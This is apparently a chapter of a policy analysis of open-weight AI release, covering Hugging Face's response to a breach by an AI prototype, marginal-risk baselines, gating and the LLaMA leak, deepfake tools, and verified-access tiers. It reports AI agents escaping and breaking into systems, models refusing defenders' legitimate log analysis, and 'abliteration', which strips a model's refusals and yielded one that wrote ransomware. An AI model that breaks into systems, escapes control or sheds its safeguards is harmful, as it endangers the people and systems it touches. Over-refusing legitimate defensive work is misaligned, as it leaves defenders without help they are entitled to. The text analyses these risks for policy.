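### Asymmetry at the Security Council

On 23 September the UN Security Council met at France's request to discuss AI, largely because of this breach and a series of incidents involving Anthropic's models. *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Delangue, speaking by video link, credited open-source AI with helping his team fight off the attack. His main point was that the danger is asymmetry. According to *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026), published by the French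 site Goodtech, which favours open source, he saw the critical risk more in a few private companies' monopoly over powerful models than in the models' raw power. He also wanted companies to be required to publish the logs of agents that escape.

Delangue was combining two asymmetries. One is the old worry about concentration. Hugging Face met the other in July, when the attacker worked without restrictions while the defender's tools blocked its requests. The second is well documented, but it can be remedied without open weights. A closed developer could check who its customers are and relax the filters for those who defend computer systems.

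OpenAI already had such a programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, and brought Hugging Face into it after the breach. If Hugging Face had been a member in early July, it might have had a stronger model than GLM-5.2 to read its logs. Vetted access can give defenders a better tool than attackers have, whereas open weights give both the same one.

But Hugging Face, a well-known AI company that works with OpenAI, wasn't in the programme when it needed to be. A small hospital is much less likely to have signed up before it is attacked. Vetted access through an API also means sending attack logs, including any passwords in them, to another company. Hugging Face doesn't name the providers it tried in July, but if OpenAI was one of them, Hugging Face was offering the evidence to the company whose models had broken in.

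So vetted access supplements open models for defenders but doesn't fully replace them. Still, the July episode supports a narrower conclusion than Delangue's: defenders benefit from having a model about as good as GLM-5.2, which was already public. It doesn't show that they need every stronger model to be public, and attackers would get those models too.

### The baseline that rises

Özcan and colleagues complained that OpenAI had compared gpt-oss with a baseline that moves as new models come out. Marginal-risk reasoning in general has the same problem. Suppose each new model makes a certain attack 10% more likely to succeed than the last, and everyone agrees 10% is tolerable. After ten releases, the attack is about 2.6 times as likely to succeed, though nobody approved an increase of that size.

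Something like this may have happened with hacking in 2026. On Moonshot's exploit test, K3.1 Pro scored almost 48 points higher than Kimi K3, its predecessor from July, but no higher than DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash.

Both comparisons are correct, but they suit different decisions. A developer deciding whether to publish one model can fairly ask how much risk it would add, which may be very little if an equally dangerous model is already out. A government setting a rule for all releases has to consider the combined effect of successive models, so it needs a fixed baseline, such as the models of a year earlier. Kapoor and colleagues allow for baselines other than the present, so the objection applies more to how people use the framework than to the framework itself.

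A fixed baseline can mislead in the other direction if it ignores improvements in defence, such as browser patches and better models for defenders. The fifth step covers these improvements, but it is the hardest to carry out because it requires a forecast.

The risk that open weights add depends largely on how far open models trail closed ones. Alexander's estimate of about six months roughly agrees with AISI's hacking test of GLM-5.2, but both cover only released models. The prototype that broke into Hugging Face shows that the best closed models can be ahead of anything the public can use.

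Critics see the gap between closed and open models as a warning period of perhaps half a year, which helps more against hacking than against biological weapons. If the gap shrinks, testing closed models gives less notice of what open ones will soon be able to do.

Delangue also has reason to worry about the gap between open and closed models. A defender who relies on open models is about half a year behind an attacker who has tricked, stolen or bought their way into the best closed ones. In July, a model behind the frontier was enough to read the logs of an attack that had already happened. Finding the flaws in the dataset system before OpenAI's prototype did would have been harder, and nobody has shown that GLM-5.2 could have done it.

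## Gating, staged access and moderation at Hugging Face, and the case of deepfakes

In 2023 Delangue proposed to Congress an "ethical openness" that combined openness with safeguards. VentureBeat reported that it included model cards (pages that describe a model's uses and limits), which help careful users but don't prevent misuse. The other parts are controls on who can download a model (gating), when they can download it (staged access) and what stays on the site (moderation).

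### How a gate works

Anyone can download a model from Hugging Face unless its uploader decides otherwise. Hugging Face's *Gated models*, part of the site's instructions, explains how uploaders restrict access:

1. The uploader turns on access requests in the model's settings and can add questions to the form.
2. A visitor logs in, accepts any conditions, and agrees to share a username and email address with the uploader.
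3. Under automatic approval, which is the default, the visitor can then download the files.
4. Under manual approval, the visitor waits for the uploader to accept or reject the request.

With automatic approval, nobody reads the form, so users need only an account and a promise to get access. On Hugging Face's demonstration page, *Model Card for Test Gated*, visitors promise not to use the model for experiments that harm human subjects, but the gate provides no way to check whether they keep that promise.

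Manual approval can be much stricter, but the uploader decides what to check. In a forum thread, *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, one user told another that Meta's employees decide who gets Meta's models and that Hugging Face doesn't intervene in principle. A careful lab can use this system well, but gating is optional, and someone who uploads a tool for abusing people has little reason to screen its users.

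### The LLaMA leak

Even a strict gate controls only the first download. In February 2023, Meta released its language model LLaMA to researchers who had to apply for access. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, a file that people pass directly between their computers, so anyone could get LLaMA without asking Meta.

In June, two weeks before Delangue testified, senators wrote to Zuckerberg about the LLaMA leak. They feared that people would use the model for spam, fraud, malware and harassment. No known disaster followed, but LLaMA was a weak model by today's standards. The leak is better evidence about gating than about the model's danger. Meta's gate was stricter than Hugging Face's default, and it failed because one person with access passed the files on.

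People can also get around a gate without any leak, by downloading an ungated copy. In another forum thread, *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a user was waiting for Meta to approve requests for several later Llama models. The first reply suggested looking for an ungated copy, such as those uploaded by Unsloth, a company that repackages open models. Anyone Meta had turned down could have done the same.

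Gates still slow down casual users and give the developer a list of the first people to download a model. But the irreversibility argument applies however carefully the developer chooses those people.

### Staged access

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman, then policy director at Hugging Face, placed release options on a scale instead of treating them as a simple choice between open and closed. The scale runs from systems the developer keeps to itself, through staged release, use through a website, use through an API and downloadable weights, to full publication with training data and code. More open release lets more outsiders examine the system but gives the developer less control over misuse.

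Publishing the weights is a larger step than the others, though, because it is the only one that can't be reversed. Staging therefore works best if the developer withholds the weights in the early stages, when it can watch what the first users do and still cancel the rest of the release.

Solaiman had worked on an early staged release at OpenAI. In 2019 the company published a small version of its language model GPT-2, then larger ones over the next nine months, while it looked for signs of misuse. But that August, two researchers from Brown University published a replica of the largest version, about three months before OpenAI released the original. Delaying a release protects the public only while nobody else offers a similar model.

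### Deepfakes and added risk

Moderation is the control that Hugging Face itself operates, and sexual deepfakes have tested it hardest. Sexual deepfakes also provide better evidence of added risk than bioweapons do, because they are already common. Researchers can find the tools on public websites, count the downloads and, in one case, read users' requests. Those who study biological attacks have hardly any real cases to examine, so they depend on laboratory trials with volunteers.

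Some of this harm would happen without open models. *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that websites that sell fake nudes claim to have done so since 2018, for as little as 6 cents. Closed models can fail too. WIRED notes that people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to create millions of sexualised images of women and girls. However, xAI can correct Grok for all its users at once, and some of the websites selling fake nudes may well run on open models.

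Open weights also let people make a tool for targeting one particular victim. Many of these tools are LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), small files that fine-tune an image model to produce a chosen person's likeness. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable deepfake model variants on Hugging Face and a rival site, Civitai, which hosted most of them. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. The targets ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

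A download count is direct evidence that people want deepfake tools and get them, though it doesn't show how many images they made, or how many of those they would otherwise have bought from a website. Nobody has comparable evidence for open models and pathogens.

### Models of real people

In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors and deleted at least 50,000 of them. Its users had already organised to save the files. That July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face. The uploaders gave them generic names such as "Test model" so that a search for a celebrity would not find them, and set up a separate website that directed users to the right page. Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions.

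Civitai's ban shows the limits of moderating one site, because people who had kept copies of the models moved them to another. The ban probably still made the models harder for newcomers to find. Hugging Face could also have made re-uploading harder. The archivists' index identified each file by its hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents, and a host with a list of these hashes can automatically block exact copies. A determined uploader could get past the block by altering the file slightly, but these uploaders were moving thousands of files in batches.

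The publication Transformer followed up the same month with *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. It found dozens of models explicitly made for pornographic images of female celebrities, and one that sexualised a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. Hugging Face's head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, replied that the team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and invited people to report it. After Transformer sent the links, the company removed only some of the models. It did not ban the most prolific uploaders, although the archived rules in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* allow it to close accounts as well as delete files.

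By June 2026 the company had removed some or all of the content from most of those uploaders, including the model of the teenage-looking actress, but most of their accounts still appeared to exist. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described more than a dozen newly found tools from a single user, explicitly intended for making fake nudes of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress and one of America's top judges. None of the tools had an age gate, and Hugging Face did not comment before publication.

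Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual content "created without explicit consent". 404 Media points out that they don't explicitly forbid a model of someone's likeness, which a user might want for satire. Two of the re-uploaded models depicted Vladimir Putin. The satire defence hardly covers the tools in Transformer's June investigation, because their makers designed them to work with an image model that people use mainly for pornography. The software site GitHub has a clearer rule, *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*, which bans projects that are "designed for, encourage, promote, support, or suggest" making non-consensual sexual images. Its moderators look at how an uploader configures and markets a project.

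Hugging Face also relies heavily on other people to find violations. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a model opens a public discussion on the site. That may suit a dispute about a broken file, but a woman who reports a tool for making fake nude images of her would draw attention to it. She can instead write to the company's safety address, as Tousignant recommended, but either way she must first know that the tool exists.

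### Tools that run on Hugging Face's servers

Hugging Face also hosts "Spaces", small web applications that let visitors use a model running on a server. The irreversibility argument doesn't apply to them, because a user who uploads a photo to a Space doesn't receive a copy of the weights, and Hugging Face can shut the Space down.

In *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), Bouchaud and Semenzin of the European nonprofit AI Forensics audited popular Hugging Face applications, called Spaces, that produce images or video. They used a language model to read the applications' source code. Only 3% checked their output for explicit content, and none checked what users put in. The researchers then tested the models behind nine leading image editors on an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman. Seven undressed her in response to a six-word request that used no tricks to get around safeguards.

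To find out what people use such editors for, the team put its own on the site. They didn't advertise them for sexual use, and the editors returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests:

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Requests that were sexual | 73% of all requests |
| Sought to undress or sexualise the person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests |
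| Targeted a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests |
| Involved a recognisable person | 3.6% of requests |

About six in ten requests therefore sought to undress or sexualise somebody, and 95% of those people were women. The researchers couldn't tell how many of them were real rather than AI-generated. They call 73% a lower bound on the share of requests to such Spaces that are explicit, because their own Space had no sexual branding. That seems too confident, since people with an ordinary photo to edit have plenty of other tools, while people those tools have refused may try one unfamiliar Space after another. But even if the true share is much lower, many users clearly expected Hugging Face to host an editor that would accept explicit requests.

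Senator Margaret Hassan of the Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote to Delangue two days after the audit came out. Her letter cites WIRED's reporting that Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers adopt safeguards and considered it technically impossible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. Bouchaud told WIRED that the company could "easily filter" both.

The company has a point about the whole platform, which has 1.5 million Spaces running all sorts of programs. But it could start with the most popular image editors. The few Spaces that check their output typically use a ready-made tool that comes with the image model Stable Diffusion, so it should be feasible to require a similar check in popular editors. Such a check would miss some images and block some legitimate ones.

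Governments might not leave the choice to Hugging Face. Loupia (2026) reported in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that Sarah El Haïry, France's High Commissioner for Children, had referred the matter to the European Commission, the French police's reporting service and the media regulator. In June the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems made for such images, due to start on 2 December 2026. The ban also covers systems that lack reasonable safeguards against producing them. That part could matter more for Hugging Face, since most of the editors in the audit looked like general-purpose tools.

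### Uncensored models

Moderation becomes harder when the same file has lawful and criminal uses. In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 language models tagged as stripped of their safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). These were only about one in 450 of the site's models, but the tags make them easy to find.

Some of these copies are called "abliterated". Andrew Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. Removing that part makes the model much less likely to refuse but leaves the rest of what it has learned largely intact, so the copies are useful to both hobbyists and criminals.

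According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face's rules prohibit content that is designed to gain unauthorised access to systems or that attempts to generate malicious code. In early October the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose title advertised it for offensive hacking. It did not tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed that model and left up others with similar marketing. One of those still available had produced working ransomware in tests, according to its creators. The uploader of the deleted model still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3, which users could download after accepting conditions.

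Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, argues that doing so merely turns a model "into an answering machine". Refusals do hinder lawful work, and novelists and security testers can fairly complain about them. Hugging Face ran into refusals after the July breach, but an ordinary copy of GLM-5.2 was enough to solve its problem.

Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could strip out safeguards themselves. He objects to a large website distributing the already stripped models to everyone, which he calls "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Hosting therefore adds risk mostly by making these models easier to get. This matters most for people who could run a model but couldn't alter one, and nobody has measured how many attackers fit that description.

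Judging a model by its marketing is a reasonable way to punish uploaders who invite crime, but a weak way to reduce hacking. An attacker gets the same help from an uncensored model with a neutral title, so deleting only the openly criminal ones mostly leads uploaders to choose neutral titles. A ban on all uncensored models would reduce hacking more, but it would also remove them from people with good reasons to use them, and the files would probably reappear elsewhere, as Civitai's did.

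### Reserving some weights for verified users

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wants developers to decide earlier. CFG's *Beyond the binary* proposes release tiers based on demonstrated safety. Most models could stay open to everyone. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it. Others might use it in a sandbox, where they could run experiments without getting the weights. CFG accepts that some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

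Hugging Face's manual approval could serve as the final step in such a system, but most of the work would come earlier. Somebody would have to set the thresholds and test models against them, and CFG would give much of this work to government AI safety institutes. Someone would also have to verify applicants' identities and check that they can keep the files secure. For this, CFG looks to biomedical collections such as UK Biobank, which vet researchers before sharing sensitive data. Requiring applicants to accept terms would not be enough. CFG points to allegations that people used Meta's models for military purposes although the licence forbade it.

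Verified access could still lead to a leak, as it did with LLaMA. If a developer approves 1,000 researchers and each independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%. Sandboxes avoid this because nobody receives a copy, so they seem better for models whose release could do severe and lasting harm. Verified downloads make more sense when delaying the spread of the weights by a few months would be useful.

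This would hinder open research. A graduate student at a well-known university would probably get approval eventually. An independent researcher, or one at a small institution abroad, might not, and these are among the people Delangue says openness serves. Researchers in a sandbox need its owner's permission for their experiments, even those meant to show that the owner's model is unsafe. Those who download a restricted model presumably couldn't publish an altered version for others to check. CFG acknowledges that the system would need continuing money for monitoring and infrastructure, and expects developers who value openness to help pay.

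The tiers also need wide participation. CFG observes that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. In 2026 the strongest open models come from Chinese labs that have not signed up to any such scheme. The tiers would do little about sexual deepfakes, because CFG aims them at the most advanced general-purpose models, while the tools on Hugging Face are small add-ons to image models that people already have.
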